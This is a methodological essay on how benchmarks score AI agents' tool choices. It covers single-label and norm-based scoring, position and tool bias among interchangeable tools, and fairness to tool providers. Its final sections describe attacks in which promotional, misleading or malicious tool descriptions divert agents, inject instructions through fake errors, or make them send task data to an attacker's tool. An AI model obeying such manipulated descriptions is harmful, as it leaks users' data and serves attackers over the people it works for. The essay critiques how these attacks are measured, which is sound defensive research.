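The labels are uncertain because a model may answer correctly after a tool call even if the tool didn't help. If a model gets a question right a quarter of the time by itself, and calls a useless tool on all eight attempts, it will still get at least two right 63% of the time, and the question will get the "strong" label. Mao and colleagues argue that a model which knows the answer will give it without calling a tool, since it isn't yet rewarded for calling tools. That makes the problem rarer, but it would be safer to compare success rates with and without tools. If the model solves a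 question in 4 of 16 attempts without tools and 7 of 8 with them, that is much better evidence that it needs the tools than two successes with them.

They also measured the value of single steps when they prepared training examples. A committee of eight models, some of them small, answered the question before and after receiving a tool's result, and the rise in their average score was the value of that call. The same method could compare two tools by giving the committee one result or the other, if the benefit lies in the information returned. It would rate `get_forecast` and `my_weather` as equal, because the committee receives the forecast but no information about what the user gave up for it.

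### Taking the norm from successful runs

A builder could treat what successful agents usually do as the norm, which avoids setting weights or running extra trials. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) does this with runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times. For each task, the norm or "canonical path" is the set of tools used in more than half of the successful runs, regardless of order. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with the norm divided by the number that appear in either, so an exact match scores 1.

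Lee found that adherence averaged 0.525 when a model failed a task all three times and 0.665 when it succeeded all three times. These groups contain different models and tasks, so the difference might only show that strong models and easy tasks go together with conventional choices. A fairer comparison uses cases in which the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task. In those cases, adherence averaged 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones, even when Lee worked out the norm without any runs from that model's family.

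Lee concludes that agents fail because random variation makes them drift from the path. But a run can also have low adherence because it failed. In Lee's example, the norm consists of a tool that fetches data, one that writes a file and one that declares the task finished. The failed run switched to a different fetching tool, made 32 more calls outside the norm and never wrote the file. Its adherence was low partly because it didn't finish. On average, the adherence gap between successful and failed runs became statistically detectable only about three quarters of the way through. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, but unfinished runs would produce the same pattern. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between runs could affect both adherence and success, and proposes an experiment to settle the question.

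Even if adherence helps agents succeed, it is a poor test of a single choice. Suppose the user wants tomorrow's forecast for Paris in their calendar, and every successful run uses one forecast tool and one calendar tool. If 60% of those runs use `get_forecast` and 40% use `weather_outlook`, the norm is `get_forecast` and the calendar tool. A run with `get_forecast` scores 1, while a run with `weather_outlook` scores 0.33 for an equally good result, because only one of the three tools found in the run or the norm is in both. If the runs are evenly split, neither forecast tool is in the norm, and both kinds of run score 0.5.

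Lee admits that the method assumes one dominant strategy, and that when several routes are equally valid, the norm shrinks to the tools they share. Lee argues that this makes the overall finding conservative, because it blurs the difference between success and failure. That may be true of an average over hundreds of cases, but an individual agent can still lose marks for taking the less popular route. By Lee's measure, there was strong agreement among successful runs for only 58% of the tasks studied.

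Popularity says nothing about cost or privacy either. If most successful runs got their forecast from `my_weather`, it would become the norm.

In *AppSelectBench*, Chen, Solodko and colleagues (2025) ask a model which of 100 desktop applications to open for a request, and they accept any application in an annotated set. For a question about today's weather, they accept Bing Search, Google Search, Weather, Microsoft Edge and Google Chrome. For a request to find and play the song "Shape of You", they accept only Spotify, although YouTube is also in the benchmark and could play it.

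Three reviewers checked each request in a 10% sample and rated the accepted applications as correct 99.8% of the time. They judged whether the listed applications suited the request, so a set that leaves out YouTube could still pass. Missing alternatives may partly explain why models averaged only 35.4% accuracy on music and media players. Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty of that category to its many near-substitutes, but an incomplete set would also do the most harm in such a category.

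The benchmark treats all five weather applications as equally correct, so it tests whether the chosen application is sufficient. It gives no extra credit for opening the Weather application, which is built for the task, rather than a browser, where the user still has to search.

### Whose priorities the score reflects

The main objection to scoring appropriateness is that it brings in the evaluator's values, so a plain pass or fail seems more objective. A user who asks about the weather in Paris doesn't say how much weight to give privacy, so the evaluator has to decide. Two evaluators who chose different weights could name different winners from the same runs, and a company could pick weights that favour its own agent.

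Readers can at least see stated weights and argue with them. The other standards also depend on values but leave them unstated. Checking only the quality of the forecast gives accuracy a weight of 1 and price and privacy weights of zero, so `get_forecast` and `my_weather` tie at 0.9. A single label reflects whatever priorities the person who chose it had, unless it came from a random draw of tools, in which case it reflects no one's. A norm based on successful runs reflects the habits of the models that produced them.

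This reply shows that the alternatives aren't neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular set of weights. The best sources for weights are the user's request and the operator's instructions, since the agent can read both. Where those don't settle the weights, a builder can ask people what they prefer, as Han and colleagues did, but the answers reflect the preferences of the people asked. Han and colleagues warn that their results may reflect local expectations of service, because the tasks cover only ride-booking in Chinese. Someone worried about missing a flight might welcome the extra message that those annotators counted as a nuisance.

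Builders can make a score useful to people with different priorities by publishing the separate results for accuracy, price and privacy, so that readers can apply their own weights. They can also report the weights at which the verdict changes, which people can agree on even if they disagree about what matters. In the weather example, `get_forecast` leads `weather_outlook` by 0.2 on accuracy and trails it by 0.5 on price, so it is the better choice of the two whenever accuracy has more than 2.5 times the weight of price.

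## Measuring bias among interchangeable tools

If `get_forecast` and `weather_outlook` suit every request equally well, an agent that always calls `get_forecast` makes no wrong choices, but the developer of `weather_outlook` gets no business. To measure tool-selection bias, a researcher has to decide what an unbiased pattern of calls would look like.

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines bias as a systematic tendency to favour some tools "for reasons unrelated to the APIs' true relevance or utility". Its measure assumes that the tools in a group are equally useful, so it omits utility and counts any departure from an equal split of calls as bias.

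### How BiasBusters built its groups

Blankenstein and colleagues took their tools from the RapidAPI collection that Qin and colleagues had assembled for ToolLLM.

1. They picked a few tools that do common jobs, such as translating text or forecasting the weather, and used embeddings to find the tools with the most similar names and descriptions.
2. GPT-4 looked for tools in each group that couldn't do the same job as the rest. They removed those and repeated the check.
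3. They inspected and refined the groups by hand, which left 10 groups of five tools.
4. GPT-4 wrote 100 requests for each group that all five tools should be able to answer. They then read all 1,000 and removed any that favoured one provider.

None of these steps involved calling the tools to see whether they worked or gave the same answers. If one tool in a group usually returned an error, its fair share under the measure would still be a fifth of the calls.

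Each model received every request five times. The list of tools kept the same cyclic order but started from a different tool each time, so every tool appeared once in every position. This distinguishes a preference for a tool from a preference for a position, because an agent that always chooses the same tool will choose it wherever it is listed, while an agent that always chooses the first item will call each tool once.

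### Distance from equal shares

The measure is the total variation distance between the agent's selection shares and equal shares. For a group of K tools it is

distance = ½ × the sum, over all the tools, of |selection share − 1/K|

Suppose five tools receive 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the calls. These shares differ from an equal 20% by 20, 10, 10, 10 and 10 points, which add up to 60. The distance is half of that sum, or 0.3. This means 30% of the calls would have to go to a different tool to make the shares equal. Blankenstein and colleagues calculate the same distance for list positions, using the share of calls that went to whichever tool was listed first, second and so on. They then average the two distances.

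An agent that always chooses the same tool has a tool distance of ½ × (0.8 + 4 × 0.2), or 0.8. Rotation puts that tool in each position equally often, so the position distance is 0. An agent that always chooses the first tool has a tool distance of 0 and a position distance of 0.8.

| Policy with five tools | Tool bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same tool | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
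| Always the first tool listed | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Each tool and each position equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blankenstein and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. The figures are averages over the ten groups and three repetitions of the experiment.

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
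| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

Every model's choices were far from evenly split among the tools. Chance can't explain this, because an agent picking one of five tools at random 500 times would have an expected tool distance of only about 0.04.

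The average doesn't show which bias a model has, and the two biases need different remedies. Blankenstein and colleagues point out that an operator can neutralize position bias by shuffling the list before each request. Only tool bias then matters to providers, and on that measure DeepSeek moves from joint worst to best, while Qwen3, which has the lowest average, falls to fourth.

The average can also understate the share of calls that would have to move. An agent that always chooses the same tool has an average of 0.4 but would have to move 80% of its calls. Blankenstein and colleagues interpret the average as meaning that 30% to 40% of the calls would have to move, but that interpretation is only correct for each distance by itself. With five tools rotated in this way, the average can't exceed 0.5, because an agent can't choose both its preferred tool and its preferred position when the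 tool is in a different place. The highest scores in the table are therefore about three quarters of the maximum.

The maximum distance for tools alone is 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two tools and 0.8 for five. Scores for groups of different sizes can be compared only after each is divided by its group's maximum. Blankenstein and colleagues made this adjustment when they reduced one group to two, three or four tools. The result depended more on which tools remained than on how many remained.

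Within a group of interchangeable tools, models mostly either favoured a particular tool or, when they had no strong favourite, relied on list position. Five of the seven models tended to favour the same tools, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and ToolLLaMA as the exceptions.

### Where the preferences come from

Blankenstein and colleagues first looked for features of the tools that predicted their shares. Similarity between the request and the tool's description was the best predictor, but a formula combining seven features, including the tool's age and number of parameters, explained less than 40% of the variation in shares for every model.

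They then changed the tools' names and descriptions and measured how far each model's shares moved, again using total variation distance. Replacing the description of the most popular tool in each group with random text moved Gemini's shares by 0.419 on average. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved them by 0.338. Changing only the names usually had a smaller and less predictable effect. These averages combine very different results. In one group the swap reversed the two tools' shares, and in another it barely changed them.

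Gemini's choices among interchangeable tools became more uneven when it had less information to justify a preference. When Blankenstein and colleagues replaced every description in a group, along with the text about parameters, with random text, Gemini's distance from equal shares rose to between 0.42 and 0.43. This suggests that its preferences don't come only from comparing descriptions with the request.

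Training can also create a preference. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection tool. The tool's share of calls in its group rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, closer to the 20% it would get if calls were split equally. The measure would therefore show less bias, unless the other tools' shares became more uneven, even though the training had added a preference unrelated to quality.

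### Choosing at random

To reduce this bias, Blankenstein and colleagues propose taking the choice away from the agent. A second model, Qwen3-14B, lists the tools that could fulfil the request, and a program picks one at random and gives the agent only that tool. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, tool bias fell from 0.338 to 0.108 and position bias from 0.422 to 0.079, which lowered their average from 0.380 to 0.094.

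A fall in bias was nearly guaranteed, since random choice produces equal shares by design. How well the remedy works in practice depends on the filter. In a separate test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the tools the filter let through were valid, but it left out 11% of the valid ones. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that the remedy reduces bias without sacrificing performance. The test supports only the narrower claim that the filter rarely admits a tool from outside the labelled set. It doesn't show whether users got equally good answers from the tools in that set.

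One weather tool remained underused even after the remedy. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest that the agent may have had difficulty using it correctly even when no other tool was available. If so, the agent was at least partly right to avoid the tool earlier, and the original score counted a real difference in usefulness as bias. Alternatively, the filter may have kept leaving the tool out, in which case the bias had only moved from one model to another. Checking the filter's lists and the agent's failed calls would show which explanation is right.

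### When equal shares are the wrong target

Suppose one of five forecast tools succeeds on 95% of requests and the other four succeed on 80%. An agent that always calls the best tool has a tool bias of 0.8, the highest possible, and succeeds on 95% of requests. An agent that spreads its calls equally has a bias of 0 and succeeds on (95 + 4 × 80) / 5, or 83%, of requests. The unbiased agent therefore fails on 12 more requests in every 100.

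Real tools can differ by much more than this. *MCP-Flow* (2025) tested six weather servers on the same 13 requests, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the judge. Success rates ranged from 3 of 13 (23.1%) to 11 of 13 (84.6%). Using each server equally often would have given a success rate of 57.7%. The individual rates are rough with so few requests, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the best and worst servers.

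The most popular of the six servers, with 67,400 of about 82,000 monthly calls, succeeded on only 5 of the 13 requests. It covers only the United States, but it received the highest quality rating for the requests it did answer. If most of its users ask about American cities, its large share may reflect a reasonable choice rather than a preference for a poor tool, though the same shares can be harmful for a different set of requests.

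Tools that accept the same kind of request and return the same kind of response can still differ in quality. Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, call such tools "functionally equivalent". One of their groups contains three services for answering yes-or-no questions, with accuracies of 64.3%, 52.0% and 12.3%. Splitting requests equally among them would give 42.9% accuracy. Services this different aren't interchangeable for the user, so a benchmark builder has to check what a study means by "functionally equivalent" before treating an uneven split as bias.

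Equally accurate tools can also differ in price. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared companies that run the same openly available language models. Choosing the cheapest provider among those with equivalent measured accuracy cut the cost by a median of 50% compared with a premium provider. An agent that spread its calls equally among equally accurate providers would lose part of that saving. Always choosing the lowest price is also risky, because the cheapest provider fell below the study's minimum quality for five combinations of model and task.

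An agent can also choose badly while using every tool equally often. Suppose all five tools work on 40 of 100 requests, but only `get_forecast` works on the other 60. An agent that ignores the request and calls each tool 20 times has a tool bias of 0 and succeeds on about 52 requests, while one that always calls `get_forecast` has a bias of 0.8 and succeeds on all 100.

Opposite preferences among equally good tools can cancel out. If an agent always calls one of a group's two tools for European cities and the other for American cities, and the requests are evenly divided, the shares are equal and the distance is 0, although the agent has a fixed favourite for every request. Blankenstein and colleagues calculate the distance for each group before averaging, so a preference in the weather group can't cancel one in the translation group. If a study first added up each company's calls across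 groups, a company that got every weather call and no translation calls could appear to have exactly its fair share.

### Whether a consistent tie-break is bias

When two tools are equally useful, any reason for choosing one over the other is unrelated to usefulness. A strict reading of the definition in *BiasBusters* would therefore count every consistent tie-break as bias, including a deliberate rule to take the first suitable tool. Such a rule can be useful because it makes an agent's behaviour easier to reproduce and sends the user's data to one company instead of five.

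A tie-break does no direct harm to the user as long as the model drops it when the tools differ in a way that matters. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested this with five newer models in August and September 2026, in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*. They built their own sets of tools instead of rerunning the *BiasBusters* groups. The tools in each set differed in one part of the listing, such as the name or the parameters, and the researchers balanced the list order.

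When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models called the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials. This is a position bias of 0.42 to 0.50, where 0.50 is the maximum for two tools. These listings gave the models almost no other basis for choosing, so the results are not evidence that models have become more biased since *BiasBusters*.

The models stopped favoring the first tool listed when the request required a different one. Li and colleagues offered two email tools, only one of which could copy in a second recipient. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models called the first tool listed in 81% to 100% of trials. When it did, all five models chose the capable tool every time, even when it was listed second. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) likewise found that GPT-5.4 nano's strong preference for the first of two identical listings disappeared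 when only one tool covered the place or language in the request.

A model's tendency to choose tools by position may not be stable. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 always took the first of two order-placing tools with different names, while Wang found that it took the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. The studies used different tools and prompts, so a builder can't assume that a position bias measured in one benchmark will hold in another.

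Other preferences are harder to classify. Li and colleagues renamed one email tool's `to` parameter to `recipient_id`, and its share fell to between 1% and 10%. Renaming it to `receiver` left its share at 35% to 51%. The underlying function was supposed to be the same, so the drop would count as bias if equal shares were the standard. But the user had supplied an email address, and `recipient_id` suggests an internal account number, so it was reasonable for the models to prefer `to` given the information they had. The drop disappeared when the researchers gave both parameters the same description.

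The preference became harmful when Li and colleagues combined it with the request for a copy. When the only tool that could copy in a second recipient also used `recipient_id`, three of the five models chose it in 53% to 67% of trials. In the other trials, those models put a reasonable guess about the wording ahead of an explicit requirement. The researchers switched off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so agents that reason before calling a tool may do better.

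### What a fixed preference costs users

The tests by Li and colleagues cover only differences that the agent can read in a listing, but an agent can learn about reliability only from the results of its calls. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested whether agents change tools when their usual one stops working. The agent handled scheduling tasks with three groups of tools that did the same job, and only one group worked at any time. The working group changed without warning, so the agent found out only when calls began to fail.

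When the working group changed to one that had never worked before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite called no working tool on 57% of the turns that followed, compared with 34% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 13% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better mainly because it often called tools from several groups on the same turn, which completes the task but uses extra calls.

Equal shares wouldn't have helped these users much, because an agent that made one random call per turn would have missed the working group two thirds of the time. Responding to failure did help. Ye told the agents to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. With that instruction, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro always included the working group after such a change, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still missed it on 52% of turns.

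An agent's choice between interchangeable tools can also affect later requests for which the tools aren't interchangeable. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* found that agents tend to reuse a tool they chose earlier in a conversation, sometimes for a request that it can't fulfil. For example, an agent that picks `weather_outlook` for a question about tomorrow could use it again when the user asks about next week, even though its forecasts stop at five days. A benchmark that gives the agent one isolated request at a time, as *BiasBusters* does, can't detect this.

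### What providers are owed

An agent that always calls the same one of five equally good tools doesn't harm its user, but if developers are paid per call, the other four lose income. Blankenstein and colleagues found that models called some tools up to ten times as often as others in the same group. They argue that tools with identical functions should ideally get equal use and therefore equal revenue.

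That argument is open to challenge, because equal treatment of developers could mean an equal chance to win calls by offering a better or cheaper tool, not an equal number of calls. A person who always buys bread from one of two equally good bakeries does the other no wrong. The comparison is weaker when one model chooses for millions of people, because its choices can determine which developers stay in business. It is weaker still when several models favour the same tools, as five of the seven did in *BiasBusters*. If each model favoured a different tool, the market as a whole could still be evenly divided.

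The reason for an uneven share also matters. *From Docs to Descriptions (2026)* took 10 groups of five existing MCP servers and rewrote one server's description in each group to make it accurate and complete. GPT-4o mini then chose that server 72% of the time. The study describes this as a competitive advantage that developers should seek. Under the measure in *BiasBusters*, the same shares have a tool bias of at least 0.52, higher than the average for any of the seven models.

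Rewarding clear documentation seems fair to providers, and it may help users if it reduces badly formed calls. The study measured only which server the model chose, not whether the task succeeded. It also compared the 72% with an equal share of 20% rather than with the server's own share before the rewrite. Some of the rewritten servers may already have been popular, so the rewrite's true effect could be larger or smaller than 52 points.

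### Reference shares based on quality

A researcher can keep total variation distance and replace equal shares with shares that reflect how good the tools are. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, worked out one way to do this for systems that recommend products, songs or articles. They wanted to avoid giving nearly all the attention to an item that is only slightly better than its rivals. Under their rule, an item's share is proportional to its merit:

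share of an item = merit of the item / total merit of all the items

Merit can be any positive score that rises with the item's average result, and the system's operator chooses how steeply it rises. The table applies this to the five tools with success rates of 95% and 80%.

| Reference | Best tool's share | Each other tool's share | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20% | 20% | 83.0% |
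| Merit is the success rate | 22.9% | 19.3% | 83.4% |
| Merit is the success rate to the tenth power | 58.2% | 10.4% | 88.7% |
| Every call goes to the best tool | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |

The steeper the rule, the more it favours users over the weaker providers. Measuring the tools can't determine how steep the rule should be, but the table shows the downsides of each choice. Sending some calls to the weaker tools may also benefit users later, because it lets the operator notice if one of them improves.

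Average success rates still hide differences between requests. Chu and colleagues compared three web search services on 200 questions. Answer quality was the same across services on 85 questions and differed widely on 106, and no single service was best on all 106. Picking the best service for each question, within a time limit and with ties going to the cheapest, improved answer quality by 11.8% and cut costs by 37.5% compared with the best single service. These gains are an upper limit, because picking this way requires results that nobody would have before making the call.

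An evaluator can therefore build reference shares from individual requests. In the earlier example, where only `get_forecast` works on 60 of 100 requests and all five tools work on the other 40, an agent that broke ties at random would on average call `get_forecast` 68 times and each other tool 8 times. The agent that calls every tool equally often has a distance of 0.48 from those shares, compared with 0 from equal shares.

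But an agent can match the reference and still choose badly. It could call `get_forecast` for all 40 tied requests but only 28 of the 60 that need it, and call each of the other four tools 8 times. Its distance from the reference would be 0, yet it would fail the 32 remaining requests that need `get_forecast`. The agent that always calls `get_forecast` fails none, although its distance is 0.32.

Evaluators therefore have to measure harm to users request by request, for example as regret. They can measure unfairness to providers separately, on the requests where the tools tie, because an uneven split there doesn't harm users. The agent that always calls `get_forecast` causes users no loss and has a tool bias of 0.8 on the 40 tied requests. An operator who cares about the other providers could randomize the choice on those 40 requests without making any user worse off.

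## Measuring manipulation through tool descriptions

A developer can also deliberately shift calls between interchangeable tools by rewriting a tool's name or description without improving the tool. Researchers measure this manipulation by comparing an agent's choices with and without the rewrite. The size and even the direction of the effect depend on how they score a choice.

### One rewrite under six measures

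Suppose tools A and B can both answer all 100 requests in a test, and an agent calls A for 70 of them and B for 30. B's developer then adds promotional text to B's description without adding any information about what B does. Now the agent calls A for 20 requests and B for 80.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, if A is the labelled tool | 70% | 20% |
| Accuracy, if B is the labelled tool | 30% | 80% |
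| Accuracy, if both tools count as correct | 100% | 100% |
| Outcome check | 100% | 100% |
| B's selection share | 30% | 80% |
| Distance from equal shares | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Under single-label scoring, the agent's score falls or rises by 50 points, depending on which tool the benchmark's builder had in mind when writing the requests. In the earlier error formula, the true error rate is zero throughout, but if A is the label, the share of good choices marked wrong rises from 30% to 80%. An outcome check shows no change, because every user got an answer. The distance that *BiasBusters* uses hardly changes either, because the agent now favours B only somewhat more strongly than it favoured A. Only B's selection share shows the full 50-point shift towards the promoted tool, whichever tool has the label.

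Researchers can describe even that shift in several ways. They can say that B's share of calls rose by 50 percentage points, that B gets 2.7 times as many calls as before, that it gained 71% of the calls it didn't already have, or that it now leads A by 4 to 1. Studies of manipulation use all of these measures, so their headline numbers aren't directly comparable.

### Experiments with duplicated tools

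Real tools are rarely as interchangeable as A and B. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore took 258 requests from BFCL, each with one function that could answer it, and offered the agent two copies of that function. The copies had the same parameters, and their names differed only in a final number. Because the tools were copies, nobody had to judge whether they were equivalent.

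When the descriptions were also identical, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, correctly used the first-listed copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 76.7% and zero. The researchers then added one promotional sentence to one copy. GPT-4.1 correctly used the promoted copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of 7.48 to 1. It used at least one copy correctly in 78.9% of cases, down from 81.0% with identical descriptions. A benchmark that accepted either copy would therefore have recorded almost no change.

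In the test with identical descriptions, the copy listed first was chosen 80.2% of the time and the second 13.6%, a ratio of 5.9 to 1. If the promoted copy had always come first, a sentence with no effect would have looked nearly as effective as the one tested, and if the promoted copy had always come second, an effective sentence could have looked weak. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every request in both orders, which gave 516 cases. Under this design, a sentence with no effect would leave each copy with the average of the two rates, 46.9%. The promoted copy was chosen 78.3% of the time, about 31 points more.

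Averaging over both orders can still hide a large difference between them. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang measured how praise changed the odds that GPT-5.4 nano would call a tool, defined as its calls to that tool divided by its calls to the rival. Praise multiplied the odds by about 5 when the praised tool came first and by about 130 when it came second. A provider whose tool always appears in one position would need the figure for that position.

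Tool names need to be counterbalanced, just as positions do. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) offered two identical tools numbered 1 and 2 and averaged the results over both orders. Qwen2.5-7B still chose number 1 in 72.6% of trials. Faghih and colleagues' printed template numbers the original copy 1 and the edited copy 2. If the numbers stayed with the copies when the order changed, the experiment understates the effect of the edits. Wang avoided this by swapping the names in half of the variants.

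The two usage rates can add up to more than the overall correct rate because an agent may call both copies for one request. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1's two rates add up to 93.8%, but it used at least one copy correctly in 81.0% of cases. The difference of 12.8 points is the share of cases in which it used both correctly. It used only the second copy correctly in 0.8% of cases.

In the test with the promotional sentence, the percentages correspond to 353 cases where the agent called only the promoted copy, 3 where it called only the original, and 51 where it called both. The ratio of 7.48 to 1 counts those 51 cases on both sides, and leaving them out would raise it to more than 100 to 1. Including them makes sense if developers earn money for every call, since both developers get paid. But the 51 cases are a separate problem for a user who pays for two calls and needed one, and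 neither ratio measures that.

### The best of several attempts

Sneh and colleagues used the ten groups of five tools from *BiasBusters*. They made each tool the target in turn and had a language model revise its name and description over up to ten rounds. In each round, they measured the share of 100 requests for which the agent called the target. They report the original share, the highest share in any round, and the average of those highest shares for each model. They also tried one fixed promotional text, simplified from one by Faghih and colleagues.

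| Model | Original share | Highest share in up to ten rounds | Share with the fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The original shares near 20% don't show that the models were neutral. Five shares that add up to 100% must average 20%, even if an agent gives every call to one tool. The average can fall below 20% only if the agent sometimes calls none of the five. Gemini's 18.9%, for example, implies that it called none of them on about 5.5% of requests.

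Because tools start from such different shares, some have much more to gain than others. Sneh and colleagues adjust for this by dividing each tool's gain by the largest gain it could have made. A tool that goes from 0% to 80% and one that goes from 70% to 94% both score 80%. This is a fair way to compare the strength of two rewrites, but the first rewrite moved 80 of every 100 calls away from rival tools, and the second moved only 24.

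Taking the highest share can also inflate the result by chance. Suppose the target's true share stays at 20% however its description is rewritten. A measurement on 100 requests would typically be off by about 4 points, and the highest of ten such measurements would average about 26%. Sneh and colleagues count an attack as successful if the highest share exceeds the original one, which would happen about 90% of the time with nine revisions that had no effect. These calculations assume independent random errors, and the real errors were probably smaller because the researchers kept the agents' randomness to a minimum.

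Luck can't explain a rise to 81.6%, although it could account for part of Llama's 14 points. The fixed text is a useful check because the researchers didn't pick it from several attempts on these requests. It raised the average share more than the revisions did for five of the six models. Choosing the best revision on one set of requests and testing it on another would measure how well it works.

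Studies of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules, have a more severe version of this problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that if one success is enough, a researcher can raise any jailbreak's score by trying more often. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that a method that works 1% of the time has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts, and a 98% chance in 400. Promoting a tool in a catalogue has to work across many requests to earn money, so selection share is a better measure of it than a single success.

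A revision can also distort the measurement. When Gemini was revising descriptions, it occasionally proposed giving the target tool the exact name of a popular rival. The software rejected duplicate names. If it had accepted them, a program that counted calls by name could have credited the target with its rival's calls.

### What counts as a successful manipulation

Most studies report an attack success rate, but they define success differently, and many don't subtract the rate at which the agent would have chosen the tool anyway.

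Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MPMA*, count the manipulation as successful whenever the agent chooses the manipulated server. They tested eight kinds of server, with ten requests for each, and the manipulated server always had five competitors with the same function. They assume that without manipulation each server has an equal chance of being chosen, which gives a baseline of one in six, or 16.67%. They didn't measure this baseline, and the strong preferences reported in *BiasBusters* make it doubtful.

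The results for GPT-4o suggest that it had fixed favourites. With one style of advertising, it chose the manipulated server for all ten web-search requests but for only one of the other 70 requests. It may have chosen that search server every time even without the advertising. GPT-4o's average over all styles was 22.19%. If it had one fixed favourite in each of the eight categories, and the target was that favourite only by luck, its average would typically be about 13 points away from the 16.67% expected by chance. Its result is therefore compatible with the advertising having no effect. Gemini's average of 91.88% is far too high for that explanation.

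The result also depends on how competing servers are named and described. When six of eight servers had manipulated names or descriptions, three of the five models always chose one of the two unmanipulated servers. A success rate measured against unmanipulated competitors may therefore not hold when many competitors are manipulated too.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful only if the attacker achieves a harmful goal, such as altering a file or obtaining information that the tool doesn't need. Changing the agent's choice of tool is not enough. The benchmark therefore combines promotional descriptions with three harmful second steps. Against GPT-5, the attacks succeeded 86.25% of the time when the tool asked for unneeded information, 1.25% when it returned a fake error containing instructions, and 0% when its response impersonated the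 user.

GPT-5 must have chosen the promoted tool in at least 86.25% of the first set of runs. The rates in the other two sets were probably low because it refused the harmful instructions rather than because it ignored the promotion, since it also followed such instructions in under 2% of runs without promotion. These rates alone don't show how promotion affects tool selection.

Zhang and colleagues count the user's task as completed if the agent called the required benign tool. In the example with A and B, a correct answer from B would count as a failure if A was the benign tool. Their overall score multiplies task completion by one minus the attack success rate, so one diverted call can lower both factors. They don't compare performance with an attack-free run because it wouldn't include the choice between a benign and a malicious tool. They could have created that choice by adding the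 same extra tool with a neutral description.

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, ran that comparison for agents that use tools supplied by websites. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called a malicious tool and sent it data from the task. In one test, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never called the extra tool when its description was neutral, but called it in 93% of runs on average when the description was misleading, so the whole 93% can be attributed to the description. The starting rate was zero because the task didn't need the extra tool. If a tool does the same job as another one, agents might choose it half the time even when its description is neutral.

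In the main tests of misleading descriptions, attack success rates averaged between 36% and 61%, yet the agents completed the user's task in 81% to 85% of runs. Checking only whether the task was completed would have passed most of those runs without detecting the leaked data.

*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) counts an attack as successful when the agent chooses a malicious tool instead of the benign one it imitates. The success rate was 92.13% for GPT-5 on one set of tools and 75.18% for Qwen3.8-27B, a model from 2026. To isolate the effect of the manipulative description, we would need to subtract the rate at which agents would choose the imitation if its description were neutral. The paper separately reports how accurately agents choose when no malicious tool is present, but that doesn't measure this baseline.

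Without that rate, random choice among the tools that could do the job is a rough baseline. Comparing against it changes how some of their other results look.

| Suitable tools in the list | Expected from random choice | Reported success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 benign and 1 malicious | 50% | 88.7% | 38.7 points |
| 3 benign and 1 malicious | 25% | 75.9% | 50.9 points |
| 1 benign and 3 malicious | 75% | 95.0% | 20.0 points |

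The highest success rate comes with the smallest gain over random choice, partly because an attacker who would succeed 75% of the time by chance can gain at most 25 points. *ToolFlood* (2026) does not adjust for this chance rate and counts a success if the agent chooses any of the attacker's tools. If four of five tools on a shortlist belonged to the attacker, an agent that chose at random would pick one of them 80% of the time.

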